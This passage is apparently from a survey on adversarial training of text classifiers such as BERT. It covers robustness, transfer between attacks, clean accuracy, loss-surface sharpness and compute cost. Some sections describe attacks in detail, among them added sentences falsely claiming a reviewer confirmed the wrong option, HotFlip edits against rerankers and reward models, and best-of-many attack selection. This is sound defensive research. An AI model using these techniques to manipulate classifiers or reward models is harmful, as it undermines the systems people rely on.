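| Back-translation | 56.5 / 41.6 | 85.0 / 93.4 | 87.8 / 91.5 |

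Text-space training made BERT more robust but slightly less accurate, while embedding-space training made it slightly more accurate but, on IMDB, easier to attack. Altinisik and colleagues concluded that language models need text-space training for robustness, but in their own experiments back-translation gave the most robust classifier on IMDB without any adversarial examples. They also limited the embedding shifts to a length of 0.003, one two-hundredth of the limit FreeLB used for SST-2. Shifts that small are unlikely to protect against a changed word.

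Later results for embedding-space training are mixed. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a fast version of it on a BERT rumour detector for tweets, and the success rate of a synonym attack fell only from 58.3% to 57.1%. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that attackers usually had to make more edits after one-step PGD training, but that it generally helped less than training on altered text.

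### Does the protection carry over?

Adversarial training on one attack can give a classifier little protection against that attack or others. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, trained BERT on TextFooler's examples from SST-2, which raised its accuracy under TextFooler only from 4.7% to 5.6%. In tests against six other word-swapping attacks, the largest gain in accuracy was 2.3 points, and a simpler network, a CNN, became less robust to four of the six. These results fit the common objection that a classifier only learns to resist the attack it has seen, but BERT had gained very little protection against TextFooler that could carry over to other attacks.

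*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) is a better test because its training clearly worked against the attack it trained on, and it included a control. Khan and P attacked Laya, a classifier with 421 million weights that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. Many of their attacks add a sentence that names the wrong option, such as a false claim that a senior reviewer has already confirmed it. They trained one version on 2,818 ordinary texts plus 761 attacked copies, and a control on the same texts plus 761 unaltered copies, so both had the same amount of data.

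The attacked copies contained commands, leaked labels, character noise and irrelevant filler. Attack success fell from 33% to 3% for three kinds of added sentence that were absent from training. Training on commands alone worked equally well, which suggests that the classifier had learned to ignore any added sentence that names an option. The success rate of attacks using invisible characters and look-alike letters fell by only 3 points, from about 35%. Training on character noise alone did little better against these attacks, and it lowered the success rate of character noise itself by less than 6 points.

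Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, reached a similar conclusion about spam detection and called the transfer "class-bounded". They trained BERT on two alterations, inserted characters and invisible characters, and tested it on seven others. On the five that resembled inserted characters, it came within 2.3 points of a BERT trained on all nine. However, an ordinary BERT already caught 94% to 97% of those messages, which makes the result less impressive.

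Salman and colleagues also tested BERT on spam altered with homoglyphs, which are letters swapped for look-alikes from other alphabets. The ordinary BERT caught 41.3% of these messages, the BERT trained on two other alterations caught 79.7%, and the one trained on all nine caught 99.5%. Training without homoglyphs therefore achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement, though Salman and colleagues present the remaining gap of 19.8 points as a failure to generalise. The messages had been altered in advance, so the gain might be smaller against a fresh attack.

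Tamber and colleagues looked at transfer between more distant kinds of attack. They studied models that score texts instead of sorting them into classes, including rerankers, which order search results by relevance. An attacker either edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises. The HotFlip attack uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The figures below are attack success rates against the reranker, in per cent.

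| Training | Simple character and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 97.9 | 21.1 |
| On simple edits | 75.6 | 95.2 | 23.0 |
| On HotFlip swaps | 85.2 | 88.3 | 21.8 |
| On added sentences | 96.2 | 100 | 0.2 |
| On all of these, plus PGD | 80.8 | 94.5 | 0.3 |

Training on edits gave no protection against added sentences, and vice versa. The combined training helped against all three attacks, though each specialised version did at least slightly better on its own attack. Across all the models in the study, combined training was usually the most robust option. For reward models, which score a chatbot's answers while it is being trained, it protected against HotFlip better than HotFlip training did (the attack succeeded 64.7% of the time, compared with 68.3%). Training on added sentences also gave reward models some protection against edits, so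 the two kinds of attack are not completely separate.

The success rates are high because Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of editing, so they also counted the edits. A HotFlip attack needed an average of 62 edits against a reranker with ordinary training, 151 against one with combined training and 178 against one with HotFlip training. An attack that needs so many edits may still succeed, but a reader would notice the changes.

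Adversarial training helped the rumour detector of Chai and colleagues almost as much against an unfamiliar attack as against the attacks used in training. Their full system combines five classifiers, has a language model reword each incoming text several times, and uses adversarial training on a mixture of character-level, word-level and sentence-level attacks. Removing the adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 81.7% under those attacks, and from 82.9% to 79.3% under a fourth attack that was not used in training. The benefit probably carried over because the fourth attack makes similar changes at several of the same levels.

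These studies support a narrower version of the objection. Protection extends to new attacks, sometimes almost completely, when they exploit the same weakness as the attack used in training, but it extends poorly to attacks that work differently, for example by adding a sentence rather than misspelling a word. Training on a mixture of attacks is the natural response, but the trainer has to guess which kinds to include.

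Average results also make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can choose whatever works best. A typical unfamiliar string succeeded against Khan and P's trained classifier only 5% of the time, but the success rate was 58% when the attacker could try 34 such strings on each text and keep the best. Chai and colleagues therefore judge a detector by its worst result. Plain adversarial training reduced the highest attack success rate against BERT from 75% to 63%. Averaging an ordinary BERT's predictions over reworded versions of the text reduced it to 32%, so adversarial training was far from the most effective defence for this task.

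### When clean accuracy rises and when it falls

Robust image classifiers are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the best ordinary models classify about 88% of unaltered images correctly, while the best robust models classify 77% correctly, and 58% under attack. Text classifiers seldom lose close to 11 points of accuracy on unaltered text, and some become more accurate.

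It is unclear whether A2T raises or lowers clean accuracy. Yoo and Qi found that it raised accuracy in six of eight comparisons, though never by much more than half a point, and both exceptions were on SNLI. Altinisik and colleagues found a loss of 0.9 points on IMDB, where Yoo and Qi had found a gain of 0.5 with the same model. The test set has 25,000 reviews, so random variation in which reviews it includes can't explain the difference, which must come from how the two teams trained their classifiers.

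One reason adversarial training can lower accuracy is that some altered texts no longer fit their original labels. Altinisik and colleagues give this as the reason for the lower accuracy of all their text-space methods. Chen and Ji's results are consistent with this explanation. On AG News, training on TextFooler's examples cut BERT's clean accuracy from 93.6% to 90.3%, while training on PWWS's examples left it at 93.4%. Chen and Ji did not check the labels of the altered texts, so their results are only suggestive.

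Adversarial training is most likely to improve accuracy when labelled data are scarce. In *Comparing effectiveness of regularization methods on text classification*, Lee, Yim and colleagues (2024) trained four small pre-BERT models on 600 to 1,400 labelled documents from each of four datasets. Adding embedding-space adversarial training raised accuracy in 15 of 16 cases and left it unchanged in the other. The largest gain was on Yelp, where one model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 79.1%.

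A simple example from Altinisik and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose that a model predicts y as θ · x, where θ is a single weight. It trains on squared error plus a penalty on the squared difference between its predictions at x and at a shifted point x + δ. That difference is θ · δ, so training must

minimise over θ: Σ [ (θx − y)² + θ²δ² ]

and the solution is

θ = Σ xy / Σ (x² + δ²)

Without the penalty, the denominator would be Σ x². The shift therefore shrinks the weight towards zero, exactly as weight decay does. If every x is 1 and δ is 0.5, the weight shrinks by a fifth. This helps on average when there are only a few noisy examples, because the unpenalised weight may be far too large, but it only adds error when there is plenty of data and the weight is already about right. A real classifier has millions of weights and the attack determines the shift, but the same trade-off applies.

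Text might differ from images here for at least two reasons. The first applies to training in embedding space. A slightly altered image is still a possible image, so a classifier that must give the same answer for all small changes to an image may have to ignore fine detail that distinguishes real photographs. But the points between two words' embeddings usually don't correspond to anything a test text could contain, so a classifier can become smoother around each word and still tell the words apart.

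A second, less encouraging reason may be that text classifiers lose little clean accuracy because they gain little robustness. After A2T training, BERT's clean accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes was 85.6% and TextFooler's success rate was 90.6%, which leaves an accuracy under attack of about 8%, compared with 58% for the image models. Khan and P's classifier is an exception. It resisted unfamiliar added sentences almost completely, and its clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. But a classifier can ignore an added sentence without losing useful evidence, whereas it would lose some by ignoring the difference between "riveting" and "baffling".

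Overall accuracy can also hide a rise in false positives. In the spam study, training on all nine alterations lowered BERT's clean accuracy only from 99.33% to 98.93%, but the share of legitimate messages marked as spam rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. Salman and colleagues calculate that if 5% of messages are spam, 86% of the messages flagged by the trained classifier are spam. The same calculation gives about 95% for the ordinary classifier.

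### Accuracy on other domains

A classifier often does worse on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, and adversarial training can raise or lower its accuracy there. For BERT trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, Yoo and Qi found that A2T raised accuracy from 92.1% to 92.5%, while Altinisik and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 90.0%. Both studies found that A2T lowered accuracy on outside data for BERT models trained on the short sentences of Rotten Tomatoes, by 2.2 points in the first study and 3.4 in the second. One swapped word makes up a larger part of a short sentence, so a poor substitute may do more harm there. Altinisik and colleagues also found that embedding-space PGD training raised accuracy on Yelp by about a point, whichever dataset the classifier had trained on.

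The more recent evidence is moderately favourable. Tamber and colleagues tested their search models on collections that included outside material. Combined training raised the average quality score from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker and from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever, which makes the first selection of passages. The reward model's score fell from 63.3 to 62.9.

### Which words the classifier relies on

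A classifier can give the right answer for both a text and its altered version while relying on quite different words in each. Chen and Ji looked for this with integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. One adversarially trained network correctly labelled "jacquot's tosca is a treat" as positive, and still did so after an attack changed "treat" to "cure". The most important word was "treat" in the original but "is" in the altered sentence. The word "is" doesn't make a review positive, so a network relying on it could easily misclassify another sentence.

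Chen and Ji measured this over whole datasets by ranking the words of each text by importance and comparing the ranking with that of the text's altered version. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for BERT under TextFooler. TREC is a set of questions in six categories, and FLAT is Chen and Ji's method.

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack (%): ordinary / adversarial / FLAT | Agreement of rankings: ordinary / adversarial / FLAT |
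|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.7 / 5.6 / 12.4 | 0.35 / 0.33 / 0.44 |
| IMDB | 3.8 / 23.3 / 28.4 | 0.38 / 0.34 / 0.46 |
| AG News | 11.8 / 30.7 / 32.3 | 0.39 / 0.25 / 0.45 |
| TREC | 37.6 / 40.0 / 55.0 | 0.44 / 0.52 / 0.58 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack on all four datasets, but the rankings agreed less than before on three of them. On AG News, accuracy more than doubled while agreement dropped by a third. The usual training objective allows this because it rewards the correct label for both texts, regardless of how the classifier arrives at it.

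FLAT adds such a condition. It learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary and multiplies the word's embedding by that score. A penalty pulls together the scores of each replaced word and its substitute, such as "fantastic" and "marvelous". This improved both accuracy and agreement throughout the table. That doesn't prove that consistent reasons cause robustness, because the scores also train the classifier to disregard unimportant words, which could itself help. But when Chen and Ji removed the penalty from an LSTM on SST-2, its accuracy under attack fell from 17.8% to 10.0%, so the penalty seems to matter. Integrated gradients only estimate what a network relies on, but a second technique, LIME, led to similar results.

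Yoo and Qi deleted the words that LIME ranked as most important and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. After A2T training, BERT's confidence fell further on all three review datasets, which they took as a sign that the explanations had become more faithful. It might equally mean that the classifier had come to rely more on a few words. They also found that BERT's summary vectors for a text and its altered version were closer together after training, under all six attacks they tried. Along with Chen and Ji's results, this suggests that training can bring the summary vectors together even when different words produce them.

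To see why embedding-space training had improved accuracy, Altinisik and colleagues examined individual neurons. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, picked out the neurons most closely associated with each label, and checked whether the words that activated those neurons most strongly belonged to that label. Across the eight labels they report, 33 of 71 words matched after ordinary training and 48 of 73 after PGD training. They describe the neurons as more specialised and regard this as evidence that the network had learned the task and not just memorised examples. But the results varied by label, improving for adjectives and falling from five matches out of five to zero for past-tense verbs. Because the experiment used a grammatical task, it offers only indirect support for their explanation of the gains in sentiment classification.

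## How does adversarial training change the shape of the loss?

Adversarial training flattens the loss around the training inputs, which follows almost directly from its objective. Its effect on how the loss varies with the weights is less clear. In some experiments on images and simple models, the loss becomes sharper in the weights, and in others it sharpens at first and then flattens. Researchers also disagree about whether flatness makes a classifier robust or just tends to accompany robustness.

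### Two loss surfaces

The loss depends on the classifier's weights and on the text it reads. The input loss surface shows how the loss changes as the text's embedding changes and the weights stay fixed. An attacker moves across this surface. Training moves across the weight loss surface, which shows how the loss changes as the weights change and the texts stay fixed. Each text has its own input surface, while the weight surface usually shows the average loss over many texts.

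The steepness of a surface at a point is the length of the gradient there, and the curvature is how quickly the gradient changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most curved direction, and researchers often use it to measure sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises around a point.

A classifier with two weights, w = (3, 4), shows how the surfaces differ. For a text with the embedding x = (0.4, 0.2), the raw score for "positive" minus the raw score for "negative" is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2. The text is positive, so 2 is its margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the other's. The probability p of the correct label is 88.1%, and the loss is ln(1 + *e*⁻²) = 0.127.

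| | Input loss surface | Weight loss surface |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The embedding x | The weights w |
| Length of the gradient | (1 − p) · ‖w‖ = 0.596 | (1 − p) · ‖x‖ = 0.053 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | p(1 − p) · ‖w‖² = 2.62 | p(1 − p) · ‖x‖² = 0.021 |

The factors 1 − p and p(1 − p) shrink towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct label, which flattens both surfaces. The other factors are unrelated to each other. Large weights make the input surface steep and large embeddings make the weight surface steep, so one surface can be flat while the other is sharp.

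### A penalty on the input gradient

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. For a short shift δ, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

The worst shift of length ε is then the one that Miyato and colleagues used, which points along g and makes g · δ equal to ε · ‖g‖. Training on the worst shift of length ε therefore comes to roughly

minimise over θ: average of [ L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖g‖ ]

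The penalty here is the steepness of the input surface. The weights' own gradient doesn't appear in it.

The two-weight classifier is simple enough to check the approximation against the exact answer. The worst shift points straight against the weights and lowers the margin by ε · ‖w‖. For this kind of model, logistic regression, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, write the loss under attack as

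ln(1 + exp(−margin + ε · ‖w‖))

With ε = 0.1, the margin falls from 2 to 1.5 and the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.201. The first-order estimate is 0.127 + 0.1 × 0.596 = 0.187, which accounts for about four-fifths of the rise.

Most of the rest comes from curvature, through the next term in the expansion, ½ · δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the input surface. In this example it adds ½ × 0.1² × 2.62 = 0.013, which brings the estimate to 0.200. In a network with many dimensions, the worst shift may also turn from the gradient towards a direction where the loss curves upwards more strongly. The second-order term can then be as large as ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue of H.

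The estimates get worse as the shift gets longer. The last column of the table gives an upper limit from *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) that holds for shifts of any length. This limit replaces the curvature term with ε²D²/8, where D is the largest distance between the weights of any two classes (5 in this example). It applies to shifts in the input of a classifier's last layer, which is the only layer here.

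| ε | Exact loss | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Opazo's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0.575 | 0.865 |
| 1.0 | 3.049 | 0.723 | 2.035 | 3.848 |

At ε = 0.4, the attack brings the text to the decision boundary, where both labels have a probability of 50%, and the first-order estimate already accounts for less than half of the rise in the loss. Opazo also compared the linear and quadratic terms on five image classifiers by shifting the input to the last layer along its gradient. When the shift was 0.1% as long as that input, the linear term was typically about ten times an upper estimate of the quadratic term. At 1%, the two were about equal.

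The approximation also fails when the classifier is very confident. Suppose the same weights give a text a margin of 10. The gradient then has a length of only 0.0002, and the first-order estimate of the loss after a shift of length 2 is 0.0005. The true loss is 0.693, because the shift again reaches the boundary. The loss can therefore be nearly flat around a text even when an attacker can reach the boundary.

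The argument is even less exact for text-space training, because real word swaps usually move an embedding much further than embedding-space shifts do. The gradient at the original text may then have little to do with how much the loss rises after the swap.

Curvature can undermine training as well as the estimate. A single-step attack relies on the linear approximation, so a network can learn to keep its loss low at the point one step away while the loss stays high elsewhere in the ball. The network then resists the single-step attack and fails against PGD, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, address it by minimising an upper limit on the attacked loss instead of the loss itself:

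L(x) + d · ∇L + ¼ · ‖d‖²

Here d is the change the attack causes in the raw scores, and ∇L is the gradient with respect to those scores. For the two-weight classifier at ε = 0.1, the formula also gives 0.218 if the raw scores start at 1 and −1. The squared term penalises any large change in the scores, including changes that have not yet raised the loss. On image classifiers, You and Lee found that adding this limit to existing single-step methods improved robustness and made the input surface smoother.

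### The input surface of text classifiers

There is fairly little direct evidence that adversarial training flattens a text classifier's loss as a function of its input. In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 with several methods, then plotted the loss as they added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the word embeddings. The loss rose more gently after adversarial training than after ordinary fine-tuning, and most gently after Flooding-X, their own variant of flooding.

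Random noise tests a different property from the one that adversarial training penalises. A random shift is almost perpendicular to the gradient, as Miyato and colleagues explained, and what little linear effect it has cancels out on average. That leaves

average rise ≈ ½ · α² · (sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues)

where α is the standard deviation of the noise. The plot therefore mostly shows average curvature, not the slope in the direction an attacker would choose. It supports the view that adversarial training smooths BERT's input surface in general, but it can't show how much harder the worst shift has become to find. It also covers only one dataset.

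The plot shows how the loss changes when noise is added to the embeddings, so it measures only the input surface and doesn't show what happened to the weight surface. Liu and colleagues nevertheless use it to support an argument about the weight surface. They reason that flooding steers the weights towards a smooth part of that surface, that this makes a classifier robust, and that the gentle rise in loss under input noise demonstrates it.

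In *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) plotted how the loss of an ordinary BERT changes as the input varies around normal and adversarial texts. They measured the loss against the classifier's predicted label, because a detector doesn't know the true one. Normal texts lay in wide, flat valleys and adversarial texts in narrow, steep ones.

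Zheng and colleagues give two reasons. Training repeatedly lowers the loss on normal texts, which moves them far from the decision boundary. An attack stops as soon as the prediction flips, so it leaves the altered text just across the boundary.

In the two-weight classifier, a normal text with a margin of 2 has a gradient of length 0.596. Suppose an attack has pushed another text just across the boundary, so that the wrong label leads by 0.1. When the loss is measured against that predicted label, its gradient has length 2.37, four times as long. A shift of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.27 for the adversarial text and by 0.07 for the normal one.

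Their detector uses this difference by running PGD on each incoming text to find how high the loss can rise within a small ball, then flagging texts with a large rise. PGD comes closer to the maximum for some texts than for others, which would make the comparison unfair. The detector therefore estimates how far each search still is from its maximum, reduces the step size as that gap closes, and stops all searches at the same gap.

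The table shows how well the detector separated adversarial text from normal text. Each figure is the chance, in per cent, that the detector scored a random adversarial text higher than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50.

| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 91.7 | 94.5 | 98.4 |
| TextFooler | 92.8 | 96.0 | 98.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 95.4 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| TextFooler with tightened limits | 75.1 | 90.7 | 72.8 |

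The last row uses the stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues. The detector did much worse against it on SST-2 and AG News. This may be because a strict attack succeeds mostly on texts that were already close to the boundary, so the altered texts stand out less.

The steepness around adversarial texts also depends on when the attack stops. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on images for ten steps, without stopping at the first error. They measured the sharpness of the last layer's weight surface. This measure contains the same p(1 − p) factor as the table for the two-weight classifier. The sharpness peaked at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The images ended up in flat regions where the classifier was confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues call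 the "Uncanny Valley".

The two findings are compatible, because Zheng and colleagues looked at attacks that stop just past the peak, and Walter and colleagues looked at an attack that goes over it. An attacker who knew about the detector could presumably keep swapping words until the classifier was confident in the wrong label, although the extra swaps would make the text look less natural.

### The weight surface: sharper or flatter?

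During adversarial training, the weights move across the surface of the attacked loss. Yamada and colleagues asked how the size of the attack affects the sharpness of this surface in logistic regression. They measured sharpness by the eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the weights, and compared weights of the same overall length because rescaling can change the eigenvalues. At the minimum, they found that the eigenvalues other than zero are proportional to

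ε / ‖w‖

so a stronger attack gives a sharper weight surface. The reason is that the attacked loss contains the term ε · ‖w‖. When the weights turn in a new direction, the attacker turns the shift to follow them, and this adds curvature that the ordinary loss does not have. The same training flattens the input surface, so in this model the two surfaces change in opposite ways.

The proof assumes that the gradient of the attacked loss is exactly zero for every training example separately, not just on average. With finite weights, this can happen only if each example lies at distance ε from the origin, either in the direction of the weights or in the opposite direction, depending on its label. The attack then moves every example to the origin and removes all the information in it, so no useful dataset satisfies the assumption.

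The experiments by Yamada and colleagues are more persuasive than the theorem. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and the three largest eigenvalues rose almost in proportion to ε. The surface was much flatter with random noise of the same size. When they trained a deeper network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its weight surface became sharper with stronger attacks. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack also grew, from 5.1 points with no attack to 12.8 at a common attack strength and 22.0 at twice that strength. They conclude that the sharpness needs to be reduced to close the gap. But a stronger attack also makes the task harder, which could widen the gap even if sharpness had no effect.

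Feng and Paudice (2026) tracked sharpness throughout training in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* and got different results. In ordinary training on the whole dataset at once, sharpness is known to rise to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hover there. With a step size of 0.01, that level is 200. If the loss along one direction is ½λθ², where λ is the curvature, a gradient step turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ, so when λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

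Feng and Paudice trained four types of image network on CIFAR-10. Under adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated and drifted down to well below 2/η. This happened whether the attacks limited the change to each pixel or the total length of the shift. As a control, they replaced the attack with small random changes to the images at every step. Sharpness then behaved as in ordinary training, so the constant change in the data does not explain the decline.

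One study finds that adversarial training sharpens the weight surface, and the other finds that it eventually flattens it. Part of the disagreement may come from how they define sharpness. Feng and Paudice hold the adversarial examples fixed while they measure the curvature, which is standard practice because it takes much less computation. Yamada and colleagues let the attacker respond to every change in the weights. In logistic regression, the extra curvature in their theorem comes entirely from that response.

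The choice can reverse the result even for the two-weight classifier. The table gives the largest eigenvalue on the weight surface for the same weights and text, with ε = 0.4.

| Loss | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.021 |
| Attack, with the altered input held fixed | 0.010 |
| Attack, with the altered input recomputed as the weights move | 0.050 |

The attack halves the sharpness under the first definition and more than doubles it under the second. This compares loss functions at one set of weights, whereas the two studies compared weights produced by training, so it shows only that the choice of definition can affect the measured sharpness.

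It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Feng and Paudice also analysed a tiny model in which the attacker does respond. The model has two weights, u and v, and the attacker chooses δ between −c and c. The loss depends on the product (u + δ) · v, which should be zero. Without an attack, any point with u = 0 is a minimum, and training ends at one with a large v, where the sharpness is close to 2/η. With an attack, that point is no longer a minimum, because the product stays at zero for every δ only if v is zero. The sharpness at a point with v = 0 is (|u| + c)², and Feng and Paudice prove that training brings u close to zero, so the final sharpness is tiny if the attack and the step size are small.

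Yamada and colleagues compared trained models at different attack strengths, while Feng and Paudice followed single training runs. Feng and Paudice also used squared error instead of cross-entropy, and updated the weights on the whole dataset at once instead of in small batches. The choice of loss matters because the curvature of cross-entropy vanishes as the classifier becomes confident.

Adversarial training can also give the loss sharp corners as a function of the weights. If the attacker may change each number in the input by up to c, the exact logistic loss contains c times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which has a sharp corner wherever a weight is zero. Feng and Paudice construct a dataset with one large input number and many tiny ones. The weights on the tiny numbers keep jumping across zero, and the loss rises infinitely often, whatever the step size. In ordinary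 logistic regression on linearly separable data, the loss eventually falls at every step.

All of these results on the weight surface come from images or simple models, and there is reason to doubt that they carry over to language models. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness while pretraining language models with 93 million and 170 million weights. Sharpness jumped at the first update, then fell steeply early in training, whereas in small image networks it rises. They studied ordinary pretraining, so we can't tell from their results what adversarial fine-tuning would do to BERT. But the early rise in the curve that Feng and Paudice describe may not be universal.

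### Does flatness cause robustness?

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that adversarially trained image classifiers tend to be more robust on new images when they lie in flatter regions of the weight surface. This correlation is one motivation for methods designed to find flat regions, such as sharpness-aware minimisation and adversarial weight perturbation.

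Walter and colleagues argue that if small changes to a layer's weights barely change the loss, small shifts in that layer's input should barely change it either. The weights multiply the input, so stretching the input by 1% has the same effect as stretching the weights by 1%. More generally, a small shift in the input is equivalent to some small change in the weights. The argument extends to the input of the whole network as long as the earlier layers don't magnify small shifts too much.

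They tested this on image classifiers by multiplying the last layer's weights by a number s between 0.25 and 50. A large s made the weight surface flatter, and the loss then rose much less under a weak attack. Along the path of the attack, the loss stayed almost constant and then rose suddenly.

However, multiplying the last layer by s multiplies all the raw scores by s, so the highest-scoring class stays the same for every input and the flatter classifier makes the same mistakes on the same attacked images. If the weights of the two-weight classifier grow tenfold, sharpness falls by a factor of about 50 million on the weight surface and 500,000 on the input surface. But the distance from the text to the decision boundary, which is the margin divided by ‖w‖, stays at 0.4 (2 ÷ 5 before, 20 ÷ 50 after). Walter and colleagues themselves conclude that flatness gives only local robustness, within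 a radius too small to prevent wrong labels.

Even the local guarantee from Walter and colleagues is flawed. They derive a radius within which the loss should rise by no more than a chosen amount, but they drop the first-order term, reasoning that the gradient is zero at a minimum. Opazo points out that only the average gradient over the training set has to be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples have the same input, x = 1, with two labelled "1" and one labelled "0", so the best classifier gives "1" a probability of two-thirds. The three gradients cancel out, but none of them is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a "1" example by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the formula allows. Nearly all of this rise comes from the first-order term, ε · ‖g‖ in the gradient-penalty derivation.

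A more basic objection is that the same classifier can have a flat or a sharp weight surface, depending on how its weights are scaled. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) for networks of rectifier units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

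The smallest example has one weight u into the unit and one weight v out of it. If the input is 1, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(uv − 1)², then every pair of positive weights with uv = 1 is a minimum with sharpness u² + v². The sharpness is 2 when u = v = 1, but 100.01 when u = 10 and v = 0.1. Both networks compute the same function, so they have the same input surface and the same accuracy under any attack. Sharpness in this plain sense therefore can't determine robustness.

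The usual correction is to measure each weight's change relative to the weight's size, so that a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. Both versions of the small network then have a sharpness of 2. But Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, note that the corrected measure still falls towards zero simply because the raw scores grow, so they also measured it after rescaling the scores to a standard size.

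The measure that Walter and colleagues use is also ambiguous in another way. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the raw scores equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but Opazo shows that it can make the measure arbitrarily large. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the measure on average compared with centring the weights around zero. Subtracting the average of the class weights before measuring fixes this problem but doesn't restore the missing first-order term.

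Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested whether sharpness, corrected for the scale of the weights, predicts accuracy. For one test on text, they took 50 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI, a sentence-pair task like SNLI, changing only the random seed. The models did about equally well on MNLI itself but very differently on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs unlike those in the training data. On one part of HANS, error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04 on either test set and was sometimes slightly negative. For image models fine-tuned from a pretrained network, flatter models often did worse on unfamiliar images. Sharpness correlated mainly with training settings such as the learning rate.

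In those tests, flatness did not predict how well BERT performed on unfamiliar text, even when the differences between models were large. None of the tests involved an attack, so they don't rule out a link between flatness and accuracy under attack.

Searching for flat regions during training may still improve robustness. The rescaling argument proves only that changing sharpness without changing the function has no effect on robustness, and such a search produces a different function from ordinary training. To credit flatness for any gain, an experiment would have to rule out other causes, such as changes in the classifier's confidence or in the distance from its training texts to the decision boundary.

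## What does adversarial training cost?

Training a classifier on shifted word vectors usually takes two to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and training on altered texts can take much longer. Regularisers that use no adversarial examples add at most about 30% to a training run, but some need many runs to find a good setting. Attackers can use more compute too, so how robust a classifier can become depends partly on how much compute each side uses. In one large study, attackers could keep up as a defender added compute, while increasing their own more slowly.

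### Counting passes

Almost all the compute in training goes into two operations. A forward pass runs a text through the network and gives the loss. A backward pass then works back through the network and gives the gradients. Howe and colleagues use the standard estimates

forward pass ≈ 2ND, backward pass ≈ 4ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The results are in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs. For BERT's 110 million weights and a 20-token sentence, that is about 4.4 billion operations forwards and 8.8 billion backwards.

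Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass for each text in each epoch. The table shows how many of these pairs, called training passes, each method needs.

| Method | Training passes per text | With K = 5 | Where it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | No search |
| One-step shift | 2 | 2 | Takes a single step |
| FreeLB with K steps | K | 5 | Uses every step's weight gradient |
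| PGD with K steps | K + 1 | 6 | Nowhere |

The count for PGD comes from *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024). PGD's extra pass computes the weight gradient at the final shift, and FreeLB avoids only that pass if the number of steps is the same. With the two steps that Zhu and colleagues chose for SST-2, FreeLB should need about twice as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

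Two older methods, which their inventors tested on images, save more computation. FreeAT, which FreeLB builds on, needs no separate passes for the search. YOPO uses only the first layer for most of its changes to the shift, so it runs the whole network less often. Zhu and colleagues object that if the first layer is linear, YOPO's extra changes amount to taking a larger step.

Flooding, label smoothing and a raised temperature need only one training pass, like ordinary fine-tuning.

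### Searching for words

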